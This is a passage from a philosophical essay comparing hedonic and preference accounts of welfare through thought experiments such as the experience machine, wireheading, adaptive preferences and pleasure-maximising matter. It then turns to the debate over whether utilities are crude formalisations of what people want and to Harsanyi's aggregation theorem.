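A simple model makes the role of the status quo easier to see. Let d be the extra pleasure the machine offers, r the value a person places on living in reality, and f the value she places on keeping the life she has. If she is outside, she refuses to plug in when r + f > d. If she is already inside, she unplugs only when r > d + f.

Someone with r = 3, f = 4 and d = 5 refuses the machine if she starts outside it, since 3 + 4 is more than 5, but stays if she starts inside, since 3 is less than 5 + 4. She values reality equally in both cases. Such reversals are evidence that f is greater than zero, but they do not show that r is zero. De Brigard's first version suggests that many students did value reality, because 54% chose to leave the machine even though it gave them no reason to expect more pleasure outside. Some of them, however, may have been curious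 or hoped for a better life.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the influences on people's choices and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. Both points weaken Nozick's inference, but people can find meaning in a simulation and still prefer reality when the two are equally pleasant.

Hedonism implies that life in the machine is better if it contains even slightly more pleasure than real life, and that the two lives are equally good if they contain the same amount. The 55% who sent Boris into the machine chose a life with far more pleasure. As Rowland points out, they could have valued reality for its own sake and thought the extra pleasure outweighed it. In Rowland's version, both lives contain the same amount of pleasure, and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

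The encyclopedia describes that study as badly flawed because respondents could not answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland reasonably replies that if most people had been indifferent, about half should have ticked the machine. Only eight did, and seven of those had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant. Of the 73 who chose reality, only one wrote that it made no difference.

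A second objection, known as the freebie problem, is harder to answer. When pleasure is equal, choosing reality gives up no pleasure, so someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that reality also matters should still choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, or at least suspect that it has some, but not how much. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that a real life may look better because it helps other people, which would be a moral advantage and not a benefit to the person living it.

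Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, argue that the vast majority in favor of reality disappears when researchers remove the distortions. That undermines an argument philosophers had long treated as decisive, but it does not establish hedonism, which requires either that r be zero or that people be wrong to value reality. Even if everyone preferred reality, that would only show what people want. According to the encyclopedia, the argument from such a preference works best as an inference to the best explanation: people value reality because it is valuable. A hedonist can offer another explanation, such as that true beliefs were useful to our ancestors.

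The surveys matter more directly to the preference account, but an answer given after one reading is hardly a considered preference. If f is a bias, idealisation should remove it, but if it is a woman's attachment to her husband and her work, removing it would leave out much of what she cares about. We cannot tell from the surveys which of these f is.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means producing a reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal normally responds to. Unlike a user of Nozick's experience machine, a person with an electrode in her brain needn't believe anything false. Someone who objects to the machine only because it would deceive her therefore can't object to the electrode for the same reason.

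Imagine a composer could have either of two electrodes. One gives constant, intense pleasure, with a moment utility of 9. The other makes her want the next pulse of current but gives no pleasure, as some of the brain-stimulation experiments seem to have done, so her moment utility is 0. Her ordinary life averages 2. The hedonic account ranks the pleasure electrode first, her ordinary life second and the wanting electrode last. If utility were defined over a neural signal for wanting, the wanting electrode might rank first.

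The preference account has trouble with the wanting electrode if it just adds up satisfied desires. Derek Parfit described an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. If the supply never ran out, 30 years of addiction would produce roughly 11,000 strong desires, all satisfied. Parfit thought this would not make anyone's life better. He suggested counting "global" preferences, which concern one's life as a whole. The composer can prefer a life without the craving even if the craving would always be satisfied. Tomasik expects most people who want something without liking it to wish they didn't want it, as many addicts do.

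The pleasure electrode is a harder case. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), a blog essay, suggests that people may distrust pleasure from drugs only because drugs tend to ruin lives. If some brain activity corresponds to the joy we value, stimulating it directly might produce purer and more intense joy. The essay presents wireheading as a kind of retirement for people who have saved enough to pay for their care. If this argument leads the composer to want the electrode on reflection, the two accounts agree.

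The composer might still refuse because the joy she wants is joy about something. When her sister recovers from an illness, she is glad about the recovery, and she would not accept the same feeling in exchange for her sister's health. A hedonist can explain such attachments, since caring about things outside oneself is usually a good way to be happy. But that doesn't show that the composer is mistaken about what she wants.

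### A forced procedure and a grateful patient

*Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* next imagines that most people get the electrode at age 30, and that the government forces it on the few who refuse. A man with 50 years left would have a total of 50 × 2 = 100 in his ordinary life. If the government operates on him against his will, he has a first year at −10 and then 49 years at 9, for a total of −10 + 441 = 431. Unless the policy upsets other people enormously, a hedonist who wants to maximise total welfare has to support it.

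The essay calls this repellent and considers counting only current preferences instead. Including preferences at other times would bring the problem back, because after the operation the man will be desperate to keep the electrode. But counting only current preferences fails in two simpler cases. In one, a small child insists on having a glowing coal. In the other, a pregnant woman drinks heavily, which harms a fetus too young to prefer anything.

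We could separate these cases by whether the later preference will exist whatever we do. The child will want her hand to be unburned whether or not she gets the coal. The fetus, if it is born, will grow into someone who wants a healthy brain. The man will want an electrode only if somebody first puts one in his head. So perhaps satisfying a preference should not count in favor of the act that creates it.

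This rule is too strict as it stands. Suppose a girl's parents make her practise the violin, and at 30 she loves playing and is grateful to them. The rule gives them no credit for this, though they seem to have done her some good. A defender of the preference account could say that her gratitude is evidence that they did, because she can compare playing with other things, learn how she came to enjoy it, and give it up if she changes her mind. The electrode produces the man's gladness directly. He would be just as glad if the surgeons had also taken his house, so his gladness is little evidence that they did him any good.

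For the hedonist, though, the man's pleasure is itself the benefit, so the hedonist doesn't need his gladness as evidence. This holds even if the man spends the rest of his life saying that the operation was wrong.

Another response is that the operation destroys the man and replaces him with someone else. Ben Bramble and Christopher Belshaw raise a similar worry about the experience machine, which might have to erase so much memory that the person inside would no longer be the one who chose to enter. According to the encyclopedia, however, Nozick's scenario implicitly guarantees that the person survives. The worry is weaker still for the electrode, because the man could remember his whole life, including his objections.

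### Preferences changed to fit the world

A preference can come to be satisfied because the world changes or because the preference does. Suppose a girl of 12 wants to be a doctor, but her village bars girls from secondary school. By 20 she has stopped wanting to be a doctor. She runs a household, is cheerful, and says she has everything she wants. Philosophers call her new preference adaptive because it has adjusted to what is available.

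If she is as cheerful as she would have been as a doctor, she has lost nothing on the hedonic account, or on a preference account that counts only her actual preferences at 20. If utility is a prediction-error signal, the ban can even score higher, because low expectations raise the signal. The hedonist can point out that deprivation usually brings other misery, such as untreated illness or dependence on a violent husband, and that cheerful answers may hide it. This is often true, but the case against the ban then depends on how the woman happens to feel.

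The preference account has an advantage here, because it depends on what she would want if she knew what school and medicine were like and could have chosen them. She might say she would have preferred to study. If she still preferred the household, anyone using the account would have to accept that. Insisting that she must be wrong would mean appealing to an objective list of goods and treating every woman who is content at home as a victim.

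A person can change her aims without changing how she ranks outcomes. A pianist who loses a hand may give up concerts and come to love chess, but he still ranks keeping the hand above losing it. The fox in Aesop's fable does change his ranking when he cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A utility function covers outcomes that are out of reach as well as those that are available, so the pianist's function can represent his loss and also that he has made the best of it. If the woman would still rank medicine first, her function represents the same kind of loss.

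Suppose a government has a device that rewrites everyone's preferences so that they want exactly what is already happening, without changing how anyone feels. On the hedonic account, nothing has improved, but the count of satisfied preferences rises to its maximum. This is the preference account's version of wireheading. Most people would strongly object to the device beforehand, which is grounds for rejecting it if their existing preferences take priority or if preferences created by the device don't count. If all later preferences count equally, however, those satisfied over a sufficiently long future would outweigh any objection.

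### A mind that wants to suffer

Tomasik describes a pig whose one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured. The desire is neither mistaken nor fleeting, and it grows stronger during the torture, even though the pig is in agony and doesn't secretly enjoy it.

The torture is wrong on the hedonic account but right on a simple preference account. Tomasik suspects that most preferences that look perverse are merely uninformed, but he constructs the example so that the pig's preference rests on no factual error. Idealising the preference may therefore not resolve the conflict.

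He also gives a mechanism that could produce such a desire. In an artificial mind, a fault could reverse the sign of a message sent from an emotional centre to a motivational centre. If the emotional centre sends −10 in response to an injury, the motivational centre receives +10, and the mind seeks injuries as eagerly as it should avoid them. A utility function defined over "the neural signal" then gives −10 if a researcher measures before the fault and +10 if she measures after it. No measurement can settle which number is the mind's utility, because both readings are accurate.

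Tomasik compares the brain to an electorate. On this view, someone has manipulated the outcome in this case, so what the parts of the brain felt matters more than the preference the person expresses. This gives the right verdict by moving much closer to hedonism.

A defender of the preference account can also question whether the pig is possible. If part of what makes pain unpleasant is a felt desire for it to stop, as Tomasik suggests, then a pig without that desire isn't suffering in the ordinary way. If the pig does have the desire, it has two conflicting preferences, and the defender needn't favour the one that controls its behaviour. The defender still has to explain why the felt desire should take priority here but not when Jack, the heavy smoker who wants to quit, craves a cigarette. One possible answer is that the suffering Jack would avoid by smoking is much milder than the pig's.

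### Aims without experience

The two accounts can disagree about a hypothetical machine that explores the galaxy to compute digits of pi. It plans, bargains and revises its methods when they fail, but it has no experiences. On the hedonic account, its utility is always zero, and destroying it harms only those who would miss it or need its results. If having aims is enough to have preferences, the preference account implies that blocking the machine's work makes it worse off.

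That principle is hard to limit. Tomasik notes that companies and nation states also pursue goals, and that economists describe a firm maximising profit much as they describe a consumer maximising utility. Counting a company's goals as well as its employees' interests might count the same people twice. Even a thermostat acts to keep a room at 22.5°C. Tomasik might give its "preference" a tiny weight, and he would rather frustrate ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. But if each thermostat has a fixed weight above zero, enough of them would outweigh the mouse.

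He says he does not care about companies apart from the people in them, but is more inclined to care about alien agents without consciousness, perhaps because he can imagine being one. This is weak support for counting the alien's aims, because imagining being the alien means imagining what its life is like, and by hypothesis it has no experiences.

A preference account can instead count only the preferences of beings that have experiences. Hedonists will ask why experience should be necessary if satisfying a preference can benefit someone without affecting her experience. A reasonable answer is that only beings with experiences can be better or worse off, but how well off they are depends on whether their preferences are satisfied. The preferences of the coma patient with the shaved eyebrows count because she has been conscious and will be again, even though she never experiences the shaving.

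The case may also be impossible for sufficiently intelligent agents. Tomasik cites Murray Shanahan, who argues that coping with new situations requires many parts of a brain to work together in a way that gives rise to consciousness. But Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks that some theoretically ideal problem solvers would not be conscious in any familiar sense. A utility function that depends on the answer cannot score the machine until somebody resolves this dispute.

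### Matter arranged for pleasure

Suppose engineers learn to build tiny systems that feel pleasure and do nothing else. A power supply of 100,000 watts could support 1,000 people at 100 watts each, or 100,000 of these systems at one watt each. If each person's moment utility averages 2 and each system's is 3, the totals are 2,000 and 300,000. A hedonist who wants to maximise total pleasure should replace the people with the systems. Together, the systems resemble Nozick's utility monster, a being that gets more pleasure from resources than anyone else, except that the pleasure can be spread across many beings.

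The systems might not have anything we would recognise as a life. Replaying the moment when a father finds his lost child could take far less energy than simulating the years that made the child matter to him. Friendship might also be inefficient, because each mind would need a detailed model of the others. For someone who values the raw signal, even the feeling is unnecessary, and the most efficient arrangement might be rows of neurons firing in dishes.

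A hedonist could oppose the replacement because she doubts that pleasure is possible outside something like a human life, but her objection would then depend on an unknown fact about consciousness. If she would still object after learning that pleasure needs no such life, she must think that something besides pleasure matters. She can also consistently accept the replacement and blame our reluctance on our inability to imagine so much happiness in such an unfamiliar form.

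Under the preference account, the replacement would be bad if only the preferences of people now alive count, since nearly all of them want to go on living. The result changes if the preferences of beings that engineers could create also count. Instead of pleasure systems, engineers could build minds that each want only one thing, such as for 7 to be prime, and so would always be completely satisfied. If every satisfied preference adds value, enough of these minds would outweigh the people they replaced.

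Refusing to give credit for created preferences also blocks this conclusion, but it implies that bringing a child into the world does no good for her, however glad she later is to be alive. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* treats the difference between a future with 10 billion happy people and one with many times more as very important, although none of them exists yet to want anything. A theorist who shares that judgment and adopts the rule needs an exception for new people, and the exception must not cover the minds that care only about the number 7.

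The table gives each account's verdict on the cases as described above, with the preferences that decide the matter on the preference account.

| Case | Hedonic account | Preference account | Raw neural signal | Whose preferences decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Plug in | Depends on the person; stay out if she wants real achievements | Plug in, though an electrode is better | The person's, before entering |
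| Electrode that gives pleasure | Accept | Refuse, unless she wants it on reflection | Accept | The person's, before the operation |
| Electrode that gives only wanting | Refuse | Refuse, if global preferences count | Accept if the signal is wanting; not if it is pleasure | The person's, about her life as a whole |
| Forced electrode, then gladness | Force it | Wrong by his earlier preferences; right if all later ones count | Force it | Earlier or later self |
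| Adaptation to deprivation | No loss if she is equally cheerful | No loss by actual preferences; perhaps a serious loss by considered ones | Prediction errors can favour low expectations | Present self or better-informed self |
| Preferences rewritten to fit the world | No gain | Wrong by the old preferences; ideal by the new ones | No gain unless the signal rises | Earlier or later selves |
| Mind that wants agony | Prevent it | Allow it by the controlling desire; prevent it if felt aversion outweighs that desire | −10 before the fault, +10 after it | Competing parts of one mind |
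| Aims without experience | No utility | Some utility, unless only conscious beings count | Depends on whether its internal signals count | The agent's, if it counts at all |
| Matter arranged for pleasure | Replace the people | Keep the people, unless created preferences can outweigh theirs | Build whatever produces the signal most cheaply | Existing people or beings not yet created |

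## Whether utilities are crude formalisations of what people want

Both the hedonic account and the preference account lead to conclusions that most people find hard to accept. The hedonic account can justify forcing an electrode on a man who refuses it, and some versions of the preference account recommend filling the world with minds that want only for 7 to be prime. One explanation is that pleasure and preference satisfaction are rough ways of putting numbers on what people want, and that neither works far outside the ordinary situations that made it plausible. The argument has four steps:

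1. Utilitarians introduced quantities such as pleasure and preference satisfaction to make a loose idea of what people want more precise.
2. Several of these quantities fit ordinary cases about equally well.
3. The same quantities diverge in corner cases.
4. So a verdict about a corner case may reflect the theorist's choice of quantity, and it has no authority merely because somebody calculated it.

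If the argument is sound, the hedonist may still be right about the experience machine, but she needs a better reason for plugging in than the fact that the novelist's pleasure would total 240 inside the machine and 80 outside.

### Where the argument comes from

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have often debated how to define utility. Some of the confusion, as in economics, comes from using "utility" to mean both welfare and von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers.

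Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that the pills might be more fun than research but said he would never take them. He argues that reducing all value to happiness requires showing that nothing else matters at all, which is a stronger claim than that happiness matters in every decision, or even that it always matters most. But he doesn't think discoveries or works of art have value without anyone to enjoy them, so a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room is worth nothing to him. He wants the discovery to be real and somebody to take joy in it, so a measure of joy leaves out part of what he wants.

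A statistical pattern helps to explain why such an omission can go unnoticed. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains this geometrically. If two scores are strongly but imperfectly correlated, a scatter plot of them looks like a narrow tilted ellipse, and the point furthest to the right is not the highest point. Suppose pleasure and preference scores have a correlation of 0.9 and each runs up to 4 standard deviations above average. At the edge of the ellipse, the most pleasant outcome scores 4 for pleasure and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for preference, while the most preferred outcome has these scores reversed.

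Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life*, applied this pattern to happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotion, and African countries when surveys ask about meaning. Alexander suggests that people learn the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples fit several definitions, so two people can learn different concepts without noticing. One might score Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the other scores Finland at 4.5 and Costa Rica at 5, but both would agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea.

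Alexander thinks moral theories diverge in the same way, but further. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But if utilitarians followed their theory far enough, he says, they would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious believers would find that abominable, not just second best. If the ellipse applied here, believers would still strongly prefer the most pleasant outcome, so Alexander instead compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

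In ordinary life, pleasure and preference go together largely because people enjoy getting what they want. Someone who wants friends usually has to make some before she can enjoy their company. An experience machine causes the reversal by supplying the enjoyment without the friends, so that correlation gives no reason to expect the two scores to agree there.

### Combining pleasure and preference

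A theorist who thinks each measure captures part of what people want might combine them. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on pleasure:

U = w × pleasure + (1 − w) × preference.

The table applies this formula to four options with invented scores. Its last row counts any pleasure above 10 as 10.

| Option | Pleasure | Preference | U if w = 0.2 | U if w = 0.5 | U if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
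| Dinner with friends | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Finishing a book | 5 | 7 | 6.6 | 6 | 5.2 |
| A dull evening | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Experience machine | 100 | −20 | 4 | 40 | 88 |
| Experience machine, pleasure capped at 10 | 10 | −20 | −14 | −5 | 7 |

The weight makes little difference to the ordinary evenings. Dinner always scores 6 and the dull evening 3. The book scores 7 − 2w, so it beats dinner only when w is below 0.5. Two friends with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 might know each other for years and disagree only about whether to go out or stay in and read.

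They disagree completely about the machine. Its score without a cap is 100w − 20(1 − w) = 120w − 20, which is higher than the book's when

120w − 20 > 7 − 2w, or w > 27/122 ≈ 0.22.

With the cap, the machine scores 10w − 20(1 − w) = 30w − 20. Dinner is the best ordinary option at high weights, and the machine beats it only when

30w − 20 > 6, or w > 26/30 ≈ 0.87.

The weight sets the rate at which pleasure can make up for frustrated preferences. A low weight lowers this machine's score, but a more powerful machine can still outscore the book. Even at w = 0.01, a machine with a pleasure score of 2,700 would do so, with 27 − 19.8 = 7.2. The cap limits how much an option can gain from pleasure. When w = 0.5, no amount of simulated pleasure can raise the capped score above −5. But the cap makes little difference unless preferences also have substantial weight. At w = 1, the capped machine still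 outscores the book by 10 to 6.

We can infer from someone's choices between dinner and the book whether her weight is above or below 0.5, but we can't infer anything about the cap, because none of the ordinary evenings comes near it. She would make the same choices with a cap at 10, at 50 or with no cap. Yet if her weight is 0.5, the cap determines whether the machine is the best option or the worst.

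Adding the scores is also a choice. Suppose the pill gives a scientist 8 points of joy and no discovery. If each score has a weight of one half, adding them gives her 4 points, whereas multiplying them gives her 0. Yudkowsky's view is closer to multiplication, since he thinks full value requires both.

### Does utility have to formalise what people want?

Hedonists who believe in moral facts reject the first premise. They use "utility" to mean what is good for people, whether or not people want it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a hedonist named Toby argues that Yudkowsky has shown only what he *would* do. A scientist might consistently refuse the pill but have a better life if somebody slipped it into her drink.

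Toby thinks that people who value things other than happiness have trouble imagining those things without the happiness they usually bring. Toby also argues that the preference account has to exclude so many preferences that it turns back into hedonism. If a husband and wife each want the other's life to go well, counting all their preferences seems to give each of them twice the weight of a single person. A theorist would have to exclude preferences like these and ones based on false beliefs.

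Those exclusions do not lead back to hedonism. The woman with her father's letter wants to know the truth about her own family, and that wish would survive the exclusions because it rests on no false belief. Someone who finds the pill attractive may equally have failed to imagine that there is really no discovery.

Alexander concedes more to moral realists, who believe in moral facts, than he needs to. He says that diverging measures are a problem only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on our own conception of morality, and that realists can do whatever is actually right. But realists still have to find out what is right. A realist might support hedonism on the grounds that pleasure fits our judgements about ordinary lives, but preference satisfaction fits them about as well. The argument therefore needs only a weaker first premise, that the evidence about what utility should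 measure comes mostly from ordinary cases. Rawlette and Sinhababu would reject even this, since they think introspection shows directly that pleasure is good. If introspection can show this, the argument doesn't work against their hedonism.

The early utilitarians may also have had no single quantity in mind. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, tentatively concludes that "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity before decision theory. In one of her examples, a cubic package is called "twice as big" as another. This could mean that its sides are twice as long, which would make its volume eight times as great, or that its volume is twice as great. Ordinary talk about size doesn't determine which is meant.

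Greaves also discusses an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. Newton's followers held that an object's mass does not depend on its speed, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. According to special relativity, momentum is

p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²),

where m₀ is the object's rest mass, v its velocity and c the speed of light. No quantity fits both Newtonian claims. Rest mass is constant, but multiplying it by velocity does not give the momentum. Dividing momentum by velocity gives a quantity that fits the second claim but grows with speed. For a car on a motorway the two quantities differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion, whereas at 90% of the speed of light one is 2.3 times the other. Field argued that there is no fact about which of them the Newtonians meant by "mass".

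Pleasure and preference satisfaction may be related in a similar way, though this goes beyond Greaves's claim. She is asking how to put a scale on a single ranking of outcomes, while the two accounts disagree about the ranking itself. Physicists kept both quantities and gave them separate names, so the comparison gives no reason to abandon either measure. But no experiment could show which measure the novelist should use when she decides about the machine, whereas physicists can test which quantity belongs in which equation.

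### How well the measures agree in ordinary life

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* challenges the second premise. It argues that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, and that each gain in meaning brings an equal loss of positive emotion, even away from the extremes. This last claim is too strong, because release from prison and a good doctor could give Alexander's prisoner more meaning and more positive emotion.

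The objection is more plausible for decisions that people find hard. People easily reject an option that is worse in every way, so they rule out the dull evening immediately. That leaves dinner and the book, and the more pleasant of the two satisfies preferences less. Two measures can be correlated across all outcomes and still conflict in most of the choices that need thought. The woman with the letter faces such a conflict, and her case involves no exotic technology.

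The second premise is therefore true of most comparisons between outcomes but not of most difficult decisions. This helps the theorist a little, because difficult decisions are evidence about how much weight people give to pleasure. They are much weaker evidence about whether its value has an upper limit.

### Rejecting a verdict without making the theory untestable

If a theorist can dismiss any unwelcome verdict as a side effect of the formula, it is hard to see what could count against her theory. A common reply appeals to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's name for adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other. The theorist starts with judgements she is confident about and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever has less support, then checks what the revision implies elsewhere. She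 continues until she finds no more conflicts.

This method limits the excuses she can make. Suppose she keeps hedonism but adds that pleasure doesn't count inside experience machines. Her only reason for the exception is the case it removes. A cap on the value of pleasure is a better revision because she can test it on other cases. If the cap is 10, a day rated 12 is no better than a day rated 10. If she also caps suffering at −10, the worst torture is no worse than a much milder pain that reaches the limit. Most people would reject the cap on suffering, so she needs a reason to cap only pleasure.

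*Utilitarianism and its discontents*, a 2017 blog essay, describes ethics as a compromise between principles and intuitions. It sets aside the intuition that Stalin's happiness should count for less than a victim's, because belief in revenge has often been used to justify atrocities. But it treats the intuition against wireheading as a reason to reject pure hedonism. A hedonist can offer similar reasons for distrusting that intuition, such as that it comes from people's experience of drugs that ruin lives.

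Careful people may therefore end up with different theories. A hedonist who is sure that only experience can benefit anyone will give up her reluctance to enter the experience machine, while someone who is surer of that reluctance will give up hedonism. Reflective equilibrium helps each of them explain her position and see which beliefs or intuitions she must reject to hold it, but it doesn't guarantee agreement.

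The hedonist may add that intuitions about strange cases are unreliable, since nobody has lived in a machine. This is a good reason to distrust the refusals, but it doesn't make the calculation trustworthy. If people cannot judge such cases, they cannot use them to check the formula, and ordinary cases cannot show which formula is right because several fit them.

Calculation deserves more trust than intuition when a case differs from ordinary ones only in number. Few people can picture the difference between a million deaths and a billion, but they have reason to think a billion is far worse, because each additional death is the same kind of loss. The experience machine, however, changes the kind of life someone leads as well as the amount of pleasure in it. The hedonist and her critic disagree about whether that change matters.

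Some people would rather not answer extreme thought experiments. One commenter on Alexander's essay says he has no good answer when both sides are repugnant, and doubts that anyone does. He thinks a moral theory should come with a description of the worlds in which it works. Another commenter replies, in effect, that technology keeps making strange cases real, and cites factory farming, a problem people didn't face hundreds of years ago. *Utilitarianism and its discontents* recommends concentrating on cases where every reasonable definition of happiness gives the same answer. Relieving extreme poverty is a good example. Its other example, colonising the galaxy, is less convincing because the definitions disagree about what sort of beings should live there.

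A third commenter on Alexander's essay offers a more cautious rule. The theorist scales several utility functions so that they roughly agree about ordinary life, then chooses the option whose lowest expected score is highest. With pleasure and preference as the two functions, the lowest scores are 6 for dinner, 5 for the book, 3 for the dull evening and −20 for the machine, so she chooses dinner. This matches Alexander's report that he feels disgust whenever one of his values is satisfied at the complete expense of another. However, any function on the list can nearly rule out an option by giving it a very low score. Adding one that scores any evening without prayer at −30 could change the result, so the theorist still has to decide which functions to include.

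### Whether the argument favours considered preferences

If utilities are attempts to formalise what people want, considered preferences seem closer to that aim than pleasure does. They also have an advantage in corner cases. *Pinpointing Utility*, a LessWrong post, insists that utilities come only from the gambles a person would accept. If so, an interviewer can learn the machine's utility by asking the novelist about the machine, without extrapolating from her choices about dinner. If she ranks it below a dull evening, it gets a lower utility.

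Such a function also needs no separate term for pleasure. When the novelist considers the machine, she already accounts for how pleasant it would be, so adding her pleasure again would count it twice. The weighted formula therefore suits someone who thinks pleasure benefits people beyond its place in their preferences. That is a third view, and neither side has to accept it as a compromise.

The advantage of considered preferences depends partly on how the first premise is worded. They start with no advantage if the loose idea being formalised is a good life rather than what people want. They also need formalising wherever a person has no settled view, and the novelist may have none about spending 40 years in a tank. Idealising her preferences may not settle the question, as with the man deciding whether to donate a kidney.

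*Utilitarianism and its discontents* imagines a devout woman whose strongest preferences are to reach heaven and avoid hell, and supposes that neither exists. Idealising her preferences by correcting her beliefs might change her so much that satisfying the new preferences would hardly benefit the woman she was. The essay proposes ignoring preferences that depend on false beliefs while keeping the motives behind them, such as her desire for a better life. That is sensible, but the theorist has to separate the motives in her faith from the false beliefs.

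The essay also expresses doubt that there is any best quantity to maximise, because almost any function is likely to reach its maximum at some extreme. Tomasik has strong intuitions on both sides but leans towards idealised preferences. The crude-formalisation argument gives that position some support when preferences reflect what a person actually thinks about a case. It gives little support to guessing what she would think, or to maximising satisfaction.

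The argument is strongest against a neural reward signal, which is at best a substitute for pleasure. Someone who defined utility over the signal would have to worry about the hedonist's problem with the machine, and also about corner cases in which the signal does not track pleasure.

### Plural and incomparable values

Yudkowsky says he has many terminal values, or things he values for their own sake, including art, science, love and freedom. A single utility function can still represent his preferences if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Its numbers represent the trade-offs he would make, and he doesn't have to believe that art and love both contain a substance called utility.

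A single utility function does fail if some values are incomparable, so that neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a student thinks that a career in music is neither better nor worse than one in medicine. If the careers were exactly equal for her, an extra £500 a year in medicine would make medicine better. She may reasonably say that it doesn't. No pair of numbers can represent her view, because equal numbers would imply that the extra £500 makes medicine better, and unequal numbers would imply that one career was already better without it.

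A theorist can represent this with a range of weights and rank one option above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Suppose the range for w runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Dinner and the book both beat the dull evening, but neither beats the other. If better food raises dinner's pleasure score from 6 to 6.2, dinner scores 6.06 to the book's 6.4 when w = 0.3, and 6.14 to the book's 5.6 when w = 0.7. The improved dinner ranks above the original dinner but still not above the book.

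A range of weights alone does not make the experience machine incomparable with the ordinary evenings. Without a cap, the machine scores between 16 and 64 and beats every ordinary evening at every weight in the range. With the cap, it scores between −11 and 1 and loses to all of them. To make them incomparable, the theorist would also have to treat both versions of the formula as reasonable.

Incomplete rankings carry a risk of their own. Someone could swap the improved dinner for the book, then swap the book for the original dinner. Neither swap would give her something she ranked below what she held, but she would end up with a worse dinner. She can avoid this by remembering that she gave up the better dinner and refusing the second swap, but her choice then depends on her past as well as on the options in front of her.

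It also matters whether the theorist thinks there is a correct answer about the cap. If she does, she might average the machine's scores, weighting each version by how likely she thinks it is to be correct. When w = 0.5, the machine scores 40 without the cap and −5 with it. Even if she is 75% sure that the cap is correct, the average is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × (−5) = 6.25, which is more than dinner's 6, so she would enter the machine while believing it was probably a terrible choice. If she thinks there is no correct answer, she has no such probabilities to weight the scores by, and she can choose dinner without contradicting herself.

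## Comparing and adding utilities across people

After deciding what one person's utility function should measure, a theorist still has to compare utilities across people. Utilitarians rank outcomes by adding up everyone's utility, and the sum is meaningless unless everyone's utility is measured on the same scale, just as dollars and yen can't be added without an exchange rate.

Suppose Ann prefers outcome X, Ben prefers outcome Y, and their preferences yield the utilities below.

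| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ben's numbers × 2 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The first sum favours X and the second favours Y. Ben's preferences are the same in both cases, since they fix his utility function only up to au + b. X has the higher sum if Ben's numbers are multiplied by less than 1.25, and Y does if they are multiplied by more. Adding a constant to Ben's numbers changes both sums equally, so the utilitarian lacks only an exchange rate between Ann's unit and Ben's.

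Tomasik imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy cares twice as strongly as Chris, Tomasik gives her preference twice the weight. But Dorothy would try to stop every tower whether she cared twice or half as strongly as Chris, so her choices don't reveal which is true.

Economists often avoid comparing utilities across people by recommending only changes that benefit someone and harm nobody, or changes whose winners could compensate the losers. Tomasik points out that an unempathic billionaire buying a winter coat for a homeless girl would fail both tests, because he would lose a little money and she could not pay him back. Most people think he should buy it anyway, which means they are comparing his loss with her gain.

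### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Bentham told his readers to add up the good an act does to each person, but he never explained why they should add. In 1955 Harsanyi offered a justification. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better all things considered, satisfies them too.
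3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The theorem concludes that the overall value of an outcome x is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where every weight is positive. Harsanyi had people's preferences in mind, but a hedonist can use the theorem too, by ranking lotteries according to how much pleasure they offer each person.

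Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why people's utilities are added. Their argument works for any prizes, so suppose Ann and Ben will each have a good, middling or bad holiday. Each has a utility of 1 for a good holiday and 0 for a bad one, while a middling holiday has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. On the overall scale, two good holidays score 1 and two bad ones score 0. Let w be the overall score when Ann's holiday is good and Ben's is bad, and v the score when Ben's is good and Ann's is bad. The unknown is x, the overall score of two middling holidays.

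Ann and Ben could face either of two coin tosses. In the first, both get a middling holiday on heads and a bad one on tails. In the second, Ann gets a middling holiday and Ben a bad one on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. Each person has an even chance of a middling or a bad holiday in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good by the third premise.

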